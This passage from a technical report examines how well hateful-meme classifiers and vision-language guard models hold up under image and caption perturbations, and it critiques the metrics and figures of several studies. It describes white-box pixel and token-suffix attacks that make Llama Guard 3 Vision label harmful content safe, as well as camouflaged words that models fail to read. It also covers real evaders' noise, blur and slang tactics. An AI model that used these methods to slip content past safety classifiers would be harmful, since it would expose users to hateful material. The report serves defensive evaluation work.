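Comparing the two groups has a more basic problem. The caption is part of the image, so altering the whole image also puts noise over the printed words that the OCR software has to read. Much of the effect of the paper's "image attacks" may therefore come from missing or garbled text.

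Losing the text can cause a comparable loss by itself. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, VisualBERT's F1 on HarMeme's COVID-19 memes fell 22.6 points, from 77.6 to 55.0, when only 10% of the test memes kept their text and the pictures were unchanged. Strong spreading caused a loss of 28.20 points in the study by Aggarwal and colleagues. The two VisualBERT models were trained differently, so subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't give the image's contribution, but OCR failure could account for most of the fall under strong spreading.

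Errors in the extracted text can lower F1 even when some of the text survives. In the same paper, the classifier MOMENTA's F1 for three levels of harm fell from 52.1 to 40.8 on unaltered memes when its text came from PaddleOCR, an open-source OCR program. PaddleOCR had a word error rate of 52% on HarMeme and a companion set of political memes, while Tesseract's was 81%. These rates may partly reflect disagreement with Google's OCR, which produced HarMeme's original captions. A platform with a weaker OCR program could therefore have poor text before any attack.

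The drops in macro-F1 when only the caption was altered show roughly how well Google's OCR could still read the text. If it had failed on nearly every meme, VisualBERT would probably have lost around 20 points. VisualBERT lost 9.42 points when the caption was blurred and 2.24 when it was covered in specks, so the OCR probably read much of the blurred text and most of the speckled text. If the specks were equally dense in both versions, which the paper doesn't specify, most of the drop from strong salt-and-pepper noise came from its effect on the picture.

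The study has no caption-only version of the strong spreading test, so its largest falls in macro-F1 are the hardest to attribute. Giving the classifiers the original caption with each altered image would isolate the effect on the picture. Evtimov and colleagues did this with Gaussian noise, a milder kind that shifts pixel values by random amounts, and few answers flipped. Reporting how many words the OCR software misread in each altered copy would also help.

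The source of the damage affects how far the results apply to newer systems. A large multimodal model can read a caption directly from the image, without separate OCR software, but it may still read poorly through noise. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 systems, including proprietary models, on 812 tasks that required reading visually degraded images. Some systems did much worse on their most difficult kind of distortion, and systems that were more accurate on clean images weren't necessarily more robust. Performance fell considerably more on charts and tables than on document-like images. Noise might affect meme captions less than charts because captions are simpler, though the photograph behind a caption can make it harder to read than a document.

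The lack of any test with readers matters most for strong spreading, because it blurs the outlines that people rely on too. If people struggled to read the captions, a usable attack would lower macro-F1 by at most the measured 25 to 28 points.

### How much could be chance

HarMeme's test set is small, so some of the differences could easily come from the particular memes in it. Macro-F1 has no simple margin of error like the one for accuracy, because it combines several ratios that share the same counts. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derived an approximate formula for how much the score would vary between random test sets of the same size. In their simulations with more than 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

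The formula needs the number of right and wrong answers in each class, which Aggarwal and colleagues don't give. For UNITER on unaltered HarMeme, a plausible breakdown is 88 of the 124 harmful memes caught and 33 harmless memes wrongly flagged, which gives the measured macro-F1 of 78.5. The standard error is then 2.3 points, and the 95% margin is about 4.5 points either way. After strong spreading, the margin is about 5.3 points for both possible breakdowns.

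If the clean and attacked scores came from separate samples, the margin for the difference would be:

√(4.5² + 5.3²) ≈ 7 points

The actual margin is probably smaller, because both scores come from the same memes and an unusually easy or hard test set would affect both in the same way. Falls of 25 to 28 points are far larger than either margin. UNITER's loss of 16.62 points under strong salt-and-pepper noise is also too large to be sampling error. Blurring's lead over newsprint is at most 2.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. All three classifiers show the same order, but they were tested on the same memes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

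The improvements after text alterations are also small enough to be noise. Near UNITER's clean score, correcting one mistake on HarMeme raises macro-F1 by about 0.3 points, so VisualBERT's gain of 2.90 points would require only about ten more correct answers.

The other two test sets have 1,000 memes each. On Hateful Memes, where the classifiers are right about 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 3 points for a single score and 4.3 points for a difference between separate samples. VisualBERT's fall of 6.65 points exceeds the 4.3-point margin, but the largest falls for UNITER and RoBERTa+ResNet, 3.29 and 3.92 points, do not. These smaller falls could still be real, because the scores being compared come from the same memes. Checking this would require the classifiers' answers for each meme before and after the attack.

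These margins account only for the choice of test memes. Retraining the classifiers or drawing new random noise could also change the results, especially for RoBERTa+ResNet on MAMI, where strong salt-and-pepper noise lowered macro-F1 slightly less than weak noise did.

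## How newer detectors and guard models hold up

Most multimodal classifiers in the experiments so far use encoders that are several generations old. In *Rainbow Noise*, Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more recent detectors on PrideMM, the collection of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement. They trained the detectors on 3,136 unaltered memes and tested them on 1,003, changing the caption and image first separately, then together.

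The three models are MemeCLIP, MemeBLIP2 and GPT-4.1. MemeBLIP2 has a similar design to MemeCLIP but builds on BLIP-2, a frozen public model whose image and text encoders did not learn to produce matching features. GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training on memes.

### Noise on one channel at a time

The four caption changes were typos, HotFlip (character edits chosen to raise a model's loss), universal triggers (a fixed nonsense phrase added to every caption) and back-translation (paraphrasing by translating the caption into another language and back). The three image changes were a universal perturbation (one pattern added to every image), a standard set of fifteen corruptions such as blur, and AugMix, which layers several simple edits. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

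| Change | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, in the image tests | 72.6 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
| Universal perturbation | 73.6 | 75.7 | 71.1 |
| Common corruptions | 70.8 | 73.9 | 70.9 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 73.1 | 71.4 |
| None, in the caption tests | 72.6 | 78.2 | 69.8 |
| Typos | 70.5 | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| HotFlip | 68.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Universal triggers | 70.8 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Back-translation | 72.5 | 72.3 | 69.5 |

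These effects are small. With 1,003 test memes and an accuracy of about 74%, the margin of error for a single accuracy score is about 2.7 points, and the margin for F1 should be similar. GPT-4.1's score rose in four of the seven tests, which Tong and colleagues attribute to noise steering the model away from misleading details. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the largest rise was 2.5 points. GPT-4.1 may also have read the original words in the picture when the researchers changed only the separate caption.

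The universal perturbation left MemeBLIP2's accuracy unchanged and raised MemeCLIP's by 0.9 points, but this is little evidence of how either detector would hold up against an attacker with full access. The paper calls such patterns white-box, which suggests that the researchers computed theirs on the detector itself, but it doesn't name the model they used or give a pixel budget. A pattern computed on another model could have the same result if it transferred poorly, as could one with a very small budget.

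### Why the captions seemed to matter more

Caption changes lowered MemeCLIP's F1 by 2.0 points on average, and image changes by 0.2. Aggarwal and colleagues, in contrast, found that whole-image noise did more damage than caption changes. The results differ partly because Tong's team, like Evtimov and colleagues, supplied the caption as text, so image noise couldn't cause OCR errors. Tong's team also used mild image noise, and only the universal perturbation was designed to fool a model.

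The detectors may also depend more on text than on images. MemeCLIP's accuracy was 58.9% without image features and 48.5% without text features, and MemeBLIP2's was 56.0% and 46.0%. But both detectors were trained on the two sets of features together, so these tests don't show how much a detector could learn from images alone. Noise also could hardly lower accuracy in the image-only test, because about half of PrideMM is hateful and the detectors were already doing no better than guessing.

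HotFlip, one of the caption changes, may not count as a genuine attack. The paper describes it as a small number of character edits, but the printed example replaces whole words, including "trans", with random strings. A reader would struggle to recover the message, whereas the typos are much easier to read.

### Both channels together

The researchers then tried all twelve pairs of caption and image changes on the two specialised detectors, but not on GPT-4.1. Each cell shows the fall in F1 points, first for MemeCLIP and then for MemeBLIP2.

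| Caption change | With universal perturbation | With common corruptions | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.5 / 5.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 | 1.8 / 4.3 |
| HotFlip | 2.2 / 4.9 | 4.0 / 5.5 | 4.3 / 8.0 |
| Universal triggers | 0.9 / 3.0 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 3.1 |
| Back-translation | 5.4 / 3.2 | 6.8 / 1.5 | 6.7 / 3.3 |

The paper reports average drops of 3.2 points for MemeCLIP and 4.0 for MemeBLIP2, though MemeCLIP's twelve results average 3.3. The worst pair removed about 30% of MemeCLIP's margin over random guessing. Strong pixel spreading removed nearly all of older classifiers' margin on HarMeme, but it probably also damaged the OCR text, so the comparison doesn't show that newer detectors are more robust.

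MemeCLIP's results for back-translation are hard to explain. Back-translating the caption lowered the score by 0.1 points by itself, and AugMix raised it by 0.2, but together they lowered it by 6.7. On their own, universal triggers did more damage than back-translation, but with AugMix they lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Two harmless changes can combine to push a meme across the decision threshold, but the triggers should then have shown a similar effect. The two tests may have used different translations, or one of them may contain an error.

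### Problems with the figures

MemeBLIP2's F1 on unaltered memes is 75.5 in the image tests and 78.2 in the caption tests, although the test memes should be the same. This 2.7-point gap is as large as many of the reported effects, and it complicates comparing the harm from image and caption changes. F1 averaged 74.2 after image changes and 75.0 after caption changes, so image changes did slightly more harm if both are measured from the same starting score. Average accuracy, however, was lower after caption changes (72.7%) than after image changes (74.5%).

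There is a more basic problem with MemeBLIP2's scores. The paper calls its metrics macro-averaged, but the detector's F1 is often higher than its accuracy, which is impossible for macro-F1 with two classes. Suppose a share e of all answers is wrong, and a share c of all answers are correct ones for a given class. F1 for that class is:

2c / (2c + e)

This value rises more and more slowly as c grows, so the average over the two classes is highest when the correct answers are split evenly between them, and it then equals the accuracy, 1 − e. With typos, MemeBLIP2 had an accuracy of 72.4% and an F1 of 76.6, which is too high to be this average. The F1 might be for the hateful class alone, or the harmonic mean of averaged precision and recall, which some papers also call macro F1.

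MemeCLIP's scores don't break this rule, so the two detectors' drops in F1 may measure different things. Accuracy is safer for comparing them. Average accuracy over the twelve pairs fell by 3.1 points for MemeCLIP and 3.7 for MemeBLIP2, and this difference is too small to rank them.

The paper's "absolute robustness" score is no help either. Its formula is:

1 − (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / 100

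This formula works if accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but the researchers entered values from 0 to 1, so even a fall from perfect accuracy to zero would score 0.99. HotFlip, the most damaging caption change for MemeCLIP, scores 0.99965. The image-noise scores are also identical to five decimal places for MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2, although their accuracies changed by different amounts. The "relative robustness" score, which divides attacked accuracy by clean accuracy, doesn't have the scaling problem.

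Tong and colleagues attribute MemeCLIP's smaller average drop partly to a trainable image encoder, but earlier they say that MemeCLIP keeps CLIP frozen. They also suggest that CLIP benefited from its larger and noisier training data, which is plausible but which they didn't test.

### General vision-language models under noise

Two other studies added noise to memes and tested general-purpose models. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* found that noise lowered InternVL3-14B's score on Hateful Memes by 0.54 points. Adding advice based on earlier misjudgements raised the model's starting score to 75.06, but noise then lowered it by 1.72 points. The study didn't test pixel spreading, which had done far more damage on HarMeme.

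Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt*, found larger falls, with macro-F1 dropping by 11% to 15%. They tested eight models with about 7 billion parameters each, including LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. The four kinds of change they made were masking 20% of the caption's tokens, cropping the edges of the image, replacing non-hateful words with synonyms, and replacing known hate symbols with harmless icons of similar shape.

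The paper gives only this range for the unmodified models and doesn't make clear whether it means points or a share of the original score. The difference matters because the models started low, with macro-F1 averaging between 52.8 and 59.0 over five tasks when the prompt contained no examples. A 15% relative fall from 59.0 would leave about 50, while a 15-point fall would leave 44. Either would put even the best of the eight models at or below the level of random guessing on a balanced test set.

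Some of these changes also alter the meme's meaning. If a hate symbol was the only hateful part, replacing it with a harmless icon produces a harmless meme, and a model that answers "benign" is right. The experiment therefore partly measures whether a model's answer changes when the hateful content is removed.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published macro-F1 results under image or text perturbation for models released in 2026. The newest models with noise results in this report, GPT-4.1 and InternVL3, date from 2025.

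### A guard model under full access

These noise tests don't show how a guard model holds up against an attacker who has its exact weights. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) attacked their own guard model, which Meta had built on Llama 3.2 11B Vision and released for download. They used PGD to make harmful content look safe to the model, which is also what someone posting a hateful meme would want to do.

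The model classifies a user's image and text (prompt classification) and a chatbot's reply (response classification). The researchers took 100 harmful conversations whose prompts contained an image and altered only the image.

| Perturbation budget | Harmful prompts labelled safe | Harmful replies labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
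| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

The attack raised the miss rate for prompts from 21% to 70%. The model had caught 79 of the 100 prompts before the attack and missed 49 of those afterwards, a flip rate of 62%. The flip rate for replies was about 17%. Prompt classification is closer to meme moderation because the harm can depend on the image. In reply classification, the attack leaves the chatbot's words intact, and they usually reveal the harm whatever the image shows.

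Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound for practical attacks, since a real attacker may not know the chatbot's reply. But a more careful attack could do better at 8/255. If both use a scale from 0 to 1, their step size of 0.1 was more than three times this budget, so each step would push most pixels to an edge of the allowed range, making the search coarse. The 70% also has a margin of error of about 9 points, because they tested only 100 conversations.

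Text attacks worked about as well. In 100 other conversations without images, the researchers used gradients to search for a string of tokens that would make the model answer "safe" when added to the user's message. The share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 4% to 72%. On social media, such a string would appear as gibberish at the end of an otherwise readable post.

None of these results test attackers with partial knowledge. Perturbations that Shi and colleagues designed on one guard model fooled models from other families less than 4% of the time, but those perturbations were meant to make safe images look unsafe.

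### Words hidden in a picture

An attacker who knows nothing about a model's weights can also hide a harmful word so that people notice it but the model misses it. To test this, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts described in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. They removed one word from a harmful sentence and worked it into a picture in one of three ways: objects such as seashells spelled it out, parts of a scene suggested its letters, or slight darkening traced its outline. The rest of the sentence stayed visible, and the text accompanying the post was harmless by itself.

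They tested twelve vision-language models. As a control, they showed each model the same words in black on white. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model found the hidden word, and the second is how often it judged the post harmful.

| | Plain text | Spelled with objects | Suggested by the scene | Traced by darkening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.7% / 92.7% | 88.7% / 80.9% | 1.0% / 6.3% | 8.8% / 15.6% |
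| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4% / 96.1% | 87.0% / 84.6% | 0.3% / 22.6% | 5.4% / 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100% / 97.5% | 73.7% / 78.0% | 0.6% / 11.3% | 4.2% / 15.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 77.2% / 68.4% | 69.8% / 57.9% | 0.4% / 38.9% | 7.7% / 43.5% |

This is strong evidence because the control showed that the models could read the words and usually recognised the harm when the words weren't hidden. ChatGPT-4o read every word in plain text but only 0.3% of those suggested by a scene. The abstract gives 2.10% for ChatGPT-4o, but the results table lists that figure for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

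People did much better, though the gap is smaller than in the headline comparison. Four people who knew that each picture contained a word found between 95.75% and 98.25% of the words. Another 114 people, who didn't know this, judged six posts, and between 64% and 89% of their answers were "harmful", depending on the type of picture and the screen. The second group is the fairer comparison for a user scrolling past a post, and its results show that the disguise also hid the message from some readers.

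Every post in the benchmark is harmful, so there is no macro-F1, and a model that flagged everything would get a perfect harmfulness score. LLaVA-1.5 13B flagged 38.9% of the scene pictures but found only 0.4% of the hidden words, so it was probably flagging the pictures for some other reason. The researchers selected pictures partly by how well they hid the word from OCR software, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of such pictures.

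Qwen2.5-VL found about as few scene words with 72 billion parameters as with 7 billion, possibly because most of the extra parameters are in the language model and not the image encoder. When Li and colleagues trained only the smaller model's image encoder, with 500 posts of each type, the share of scene words the model found rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. Training can therefore reduce the weakness, but the test pictures came from the same process as the training pictures, so it's unclear whether the trained model could handle a fourth kind of disguise.

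### Difficult memes with no added noise

The FBHM benchmark from Bhaskar and colleagues tests a different weakness. It adapts each of 500 base memes to ten target groups, keeping the joke and layout the same. The memes have no added adversarial noise, although some of the benchmark's 25 rhetorical devices involve odd fonts or coded words. Models that did well on standard datasets had macro-F1 scores on FBHM close to those of random guessing.

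The test set has 3,000 hateful and 1,500 benign memes. A coin toss would score 48.6 and labelling everything hateful would score 40.0. Because the paper gives both accuracy and macro-F1, it is possible to work out roughly how many memes of each kind a model flagged, assuming that it answered every time:

| Model | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Hateful FBHM memes flagged | Benign FBHM memes flagged |
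|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.05 | 45.53 | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.97 | 52.39 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62 | 50.23 | 74% | 73% |

GPT-5-mini flagged hateful and benign memes at almost the same rate, and the tuned Qwen-3 flagged benign ones more often. The low scores therefore come largely from false alarms. This may be partly because the benign memes include counterspeech and ironic praise, which use much of the same vocabulary as hate. GPT-5-mini would still miss about a quarter of the hateful memes in this set if someone posted them unaltered.

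Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts specific to the standard datasets. This could explain why scores fell for models tuned on Hateful Memes. The two GPT models also fell, though they had no such tuning in these tests, and a simpler explanation for them is that FBHM's memes are harder. Untuned Qwen-3 scored 45.99, and adjustments to its internal activations learned from 500 FBHM memes raised this to 72.78. Those 500 came from 50 base memes that were not in the test set, so the model had learned something more general than the individual jokes.

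## Why the same attack can give different damage figures

The same attack can look severe when measured by flip rate and mild when measured by the fall in macro-F1, or the reverse. Flip rate covers only the memes that a classifier had labelled correctly, while macro-F1 covers every meme and depends on the mix of classes. Evtimov and colleagues used flip rate and Aggarwal and colleagues used the fall in macro-F1, so comparing a flip rate of 73% with a fall of 28 points doesn't show which attack did more damage.

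### From flip rate to macro-F1

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 memes, half of them hateful, and gets 60% of each class right. An attack then flips 73% of the correct answers in each class, the highest rate that a joint attack with dataset access achieved, and leaves the wrong answers wrong. This flips 219 of the 300 correct answers in each class and leaves 81.

| | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Benign, passed | Benign, flagged | Macro-F1 |
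|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 60.0 |
| Attack on both classes | 81 | 419 | 81 | 419 | 16.2 |
| Attack on hateful memes only | 81 | 419 | 300 | 200 | 35.0 |

Both attacks get 419 hateful memes past the classifier, but the resulting macro-F1 scores differ by almost 19 points, entirely because of the benign memes. An attack on hateful memes alone couldn't push macro-F1 below 23.1, even if every one got through, because the classifier would still label 300 benign memes correctly.

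Converting macro-F1 back into a flip rate is harder. Random noise has no target label, so it can correct wrong answers as well as spoil right ones, and the flip rate ignores the corrections. If the classes are the same size and the attack affects them equally, macro-F1 equals accuracy. After the attack, it is:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

Here a is the accuracy before the attack, r is the flip rate and s is the share of wrong answers that the attack corrects. If accuracy starts at 60%, a fall of 10 points could mean a flip rate of 17% with no corrections, or a flip rate of 50% with half of the wrong answers corrected. Aggarwal and colleagues measured small falls on Hateful Memes, but many answers could still have changed.

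### Attacks in one direction

The last row of the table is the better model of evasion because someone who wants a hateful meme to stay online has no reason to alter benign ones. The two main meme studies, by Evtimov and colleagues and by Aggarwal and colleagues, altered both hateful and benign memes. Altering benign memes serves a different goal, which is to get harmless posts removed.

An overall flip rate gives little information about how many hateful memes escape. If the correct answers are split evenly between hateful and benign memes, a rate of 73% could mean that all the hateful memes and 46% of the benign ones flipped, or the reverse.

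Shi and colleagues attacked in one direction only, making safe images look unsafe, and their results depended heavily on the text that accompanied the image. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, on one set of photographs, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with the prompts used to design it, 82.8% with new, realistic requests, and 77.6% with generic questions. A meme's author usually controls both the picture and the caption, so an attacker with the same access to the model would be closer to the first case.

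### When hateful posts are rare

Benchmarks contain far more hateful posts than a typical feed, which changes how much damage some metrics show. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts in a feed are hateful, and that a classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 benign posts. An attack halves the number caught to 40. Missed hateful posts triple from 20 to 60, but macro-F1 falls only from 60.5 to 54.9, and accuracy from 94.85% to 94.45%. The flip rate among posts classified correctly before the attack is 50% for hateful posts and 0.4% overall.

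The next table shows the same attack in other settings. In every row, the share of hateful posts that the classifier misses rises from 20% to 60%.

| Hateful share of posts | Benign posts wrongly flagged | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 87.4 | 64.8 |
| 1% | 5% | 60.5 | 54.9 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| 1% | 0.08% | 92.5 | 76.9 |

In the second row, there are six false alarms for every hateful post caught, so F1 for the hateful class is low even before the attack and has little room to fall. The last row has only 8 false alarms among 9,900 benign posts, so the same attack lowers F1 by almost 16 points.

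Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) suggests that even 1% is a high share. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. The report also puts Facebook's enforcement precision at about 91%. This is close to the precision in the last row of the table, where 80 of the 88 flagged posts are hateful, but Meta's figure covers its enforcement as a whole rather than one classifier.

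The false alarm rate also depends on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. A precision of 91% implies that about 9% of enforcement actions are mistakes. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of enforcement actions.

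The example also assumes that everyone who posts hateful content uses the attack. If only 10 of the 100 hateful posts were altered, and the classifier caught 4 of those instead of 8, total misses would rise from 20 to 24. A platform could easily overlook that change in its overall figures, even though the attack worked just as well for the people who used it.

### The decision threshold

Benchmark classifiers usually pick the label with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A platform that wants fewer wrongful removals can require a higher score before it acts. This also makes evasion easier, because an attacker doesn't have to lower a hateful post's score as much to get it below the threshold.

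Suppose five hateful memes score 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and an attack lowers each score by 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all five before the attack and three afterwards, a flip rate of 40%. At a threshold of 0.8, it catches two before the same attack and none afterwards, a flip rate of 100%.

Meta's recent history shows a similar trade-off between wrongful removals and missed posts. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce over-enforcement. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that rise along with a significant drop in the number of posts removed for hateful content. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules and scaled back proactive enforcement, so these figures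 don't isolate the effect of a threshold.

### Pixel budgets and readable memes

Evtimov and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, though they don't specify the range. Shi and colleagues tested 8/255 and 16/255. Doubling the budget raised their success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points on each guard model. On images designed against Llama Guard 3 Vision, it also raised LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, from 0.21 to 0.31.

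Those attackers had full access, and most of their attacks already worked at the smaller budget. The budget probably matters more to an attacker with only a surrogate. In the linear approximation for transfer, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to ε, so a budget of 8/255 would produce about 31% of the rise at 0.1. The flip rate wouldn't necessarily fall by the same proportion, because it also depends on how close each meme is to the threshold. Evtimov and colleagues used one budget throughout, so their results don't show how far the 44% flip rate for image attacks with dataset access would fall at a smaller one.

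A flipped label is useful to an evader only if people still understand the meme. In the first example, 219 hateful memes newly escaped detection. If readers could follow 80% of them, 175 would be usable, and counting only those would lower the flip rate from 73% to 58%. The loss could be larger if the changes that mislead the classifier also confuse people. Neither of the main meme studies reports asking readers whether they understood the altered memes, so some of the attacks counted as successful may have produced memes that nobody would understand.

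### Repeated attempts

Laboratory figures usually count one altered copy of each meme, but a person can post many. If each copy escapes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k copies escapes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The best image result for a skilled attacker who had none of the system's components was a p of 17%. At that rate, ten copies give an 84% chance that at least one escapes, if each copy's outcome is independent. That assumption favors the attacker. If the same 17% of memes escape every time and the rest never do, making ten copies of a meme doesn't improve its chance of escaping.

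In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied altered pornographic adverts on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found many repeated attempts. One campaign used 1,238 variants of a single picture. On Tieba, 251 users posted another advert a total of 4,171 times.

An attacker who repeats an attack risks having the account banned. Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved by the end of August 2018, though 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Bans matter less to an attacker with spare accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a case, listed under fraud rather than hate, in which one operation had mass-produced about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, probably to stockpile for later use.

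A platform may respond to the pattern of attempts as well as to each post. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to block attacks at scale. An attacker has to get past every layer, and the system doesn't respond instantly. A success rate against one classifier therefore overstates success against such a system.

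A flip rate doesn't measure how long a post stays up or how many people see it, so it doesn't capture harm done before the post is removed. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 adverts on Meta's platforms for services that create fake nude images of real people. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but the adverts had reached millions of users.

### What evaders do in practice

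Yuan and colleagues collected about four million images from popular posts and searched them for pornographic adverts that had evaded at least one of four detectors, including Google's and Baidu's. They found 4,353 and sorted the alterations in these images into seven types. Many images had more than one type.

| Alteration | Share of the adverts |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 34.8% |
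| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested noise and blur, among other changes. However, evaders may use much stronger noise than most experiments allow. When Yuan and colleagues added noise to ordinary pornographic images to measure its effect, their mildest setting had a variance of 0.083. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.29, nearly three times the perturbation limit that Evtimov and colleagues used. The 5% to 8% flip rate for random noise on Hateful Memes may therefore understate how often an unskilled evader could succeed by visibly degrading the image.

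All four detectors missed 35.6% of the adverts. The researchers included only images that had already evaded at least one detector, so this isn't the success rate of a typical attempt. They also found the images on the platforms, so the sample excluded adverts that the platforms had blocked at upload.

The team looked for nearly imperceptible, gradient-designed perturbations among the adverts and found none. They tested their search tool on 200 such images, which they made with a gradient method, and it flagged 196. But they looked only for high-quality images that evaded all four detectors. A perturbation designed for one detector might not have fooled the other three, so the search could have missed it.

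Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that real attackers of machine learning systems in general mostly use simple tactics. They found no incidents involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike the training data, and the techniques in a small subset of the others had been known for decades. This sample would exclude any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, which is what an attacker with a good surrogate would aim for. In their presentation, the researchers say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

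More recent papers on other kinds of detector make related points. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion, also says there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, and it favours the view that blind changes are the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes and keep the ones that work best. This requires a model or service to test against, but no gradients.

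Evaders also alter text. Some of the adverts that Yuan and colleagues found had hollow or handwritten lettering that OCR struggles to read, and more than 200 replaced keywords with slang, emojis or words that sound alike. *The Scam Ad Machine Part II*, by the security vendor Gen Digital, describes scam adverts on Meta's platforms with Unicode changes that leave the text readable to people. These cases are evidence that evaders make the kind of text changes used in the meme experiments.

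This evidence therefore best supports the laboratory adversary who has no model and makes visible changes, based at most on a guess about how moderation works. None of these sources documents an evader who used a platform's training data or a copy of its image encoder. The results for adversaries with that access show what a capable person could do with part of a system, but not how often anyone does it.

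One likely reason is that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue. They cite a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in which the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Gradient attacks could become more attractive if platforms got better at detecting visible alterations, or if AI tools made the attacks easier to build. Meta's threat report says that AI appears to be lowering the skill needed to develop offensive software, though its evidence is requests for things like exploit code, not attacks against image classifiers.

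The field evidence also comes from adverts, scams and phishing, and may not fully apply to hateful memes. A pornographic advert can lose much of its picture and still work if the contact details are readable. A hateful meme may depend on a particular face or symbol as well as the caption, so noise could destroy its message sooner.

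## Defences and what they recover

A defence can reduce the drop in a classifier's score under attack by raising the score under attack or by lowering the score without an attack. Judging a defence therefore requires both scores, and not every study reports both.

### Training on altered copies and noisy features

Aggarwal and colleagues tried to harden UNITER against their nine alterations with two training methods, used separately and combined. They kept the alterations out of training so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to recognise those nine.

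The first method, contrastive learning, teaches a model to give a meme and an altered copy of it similar features. For each training meme, the software blurs the picture, adds random noise, shifts its colours, flips it or turns it grey. It also changes the caption's letter case, swaps in similar-looking characters or adds typos. The model turns every original and copy into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity s measures how closely two lists match. For an original i and its copy j, the loss is:

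ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

The sum covers every item in the training batch except i. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how much the most similar items dominate the sum. In a batch of two memes and their copies, a meme with a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to the other two items has a loss of 0.34. If the similarity to its copy drops to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.85. The team computed this loss for each channel and added it to the ordinary classification loss.

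The loss doesn't use labels, so it pushes two hateful memes apart just as it does a hateful meme and a benign one. The model had also trained on some of the attack types, since the training changes include blur and random noise.

The second method, VILLA, adds small disturbances to the features instead of the pixels. It disturbs either the image's region features or the text features, but not both at once, and trains the classifier to still give the right label. The best version used Gaussian noise during fine-tuning. The classifier improved with up to about five disturbed examples of each meme, then got worse with more. The third method averages the probabilities from the two hardened classifiers.

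The table shows how each defence changed UNITER's mean macro-F1 over the nine alterations, in points.

| Defence | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | −0.06 | −1.37 | −7.78 |
| VILLA | +2.27 | +0.48 | −3.22 |
| Average of the two | +2.52 | +0.85 | −2.28 |

Contrastive learning by itself didn't raise the mean on any dataset. The average did best on all three, but its gain on HarMeme was less than a tenth of the 9.94 points lost to the attacks, or about three more correct answers among 354 memes.

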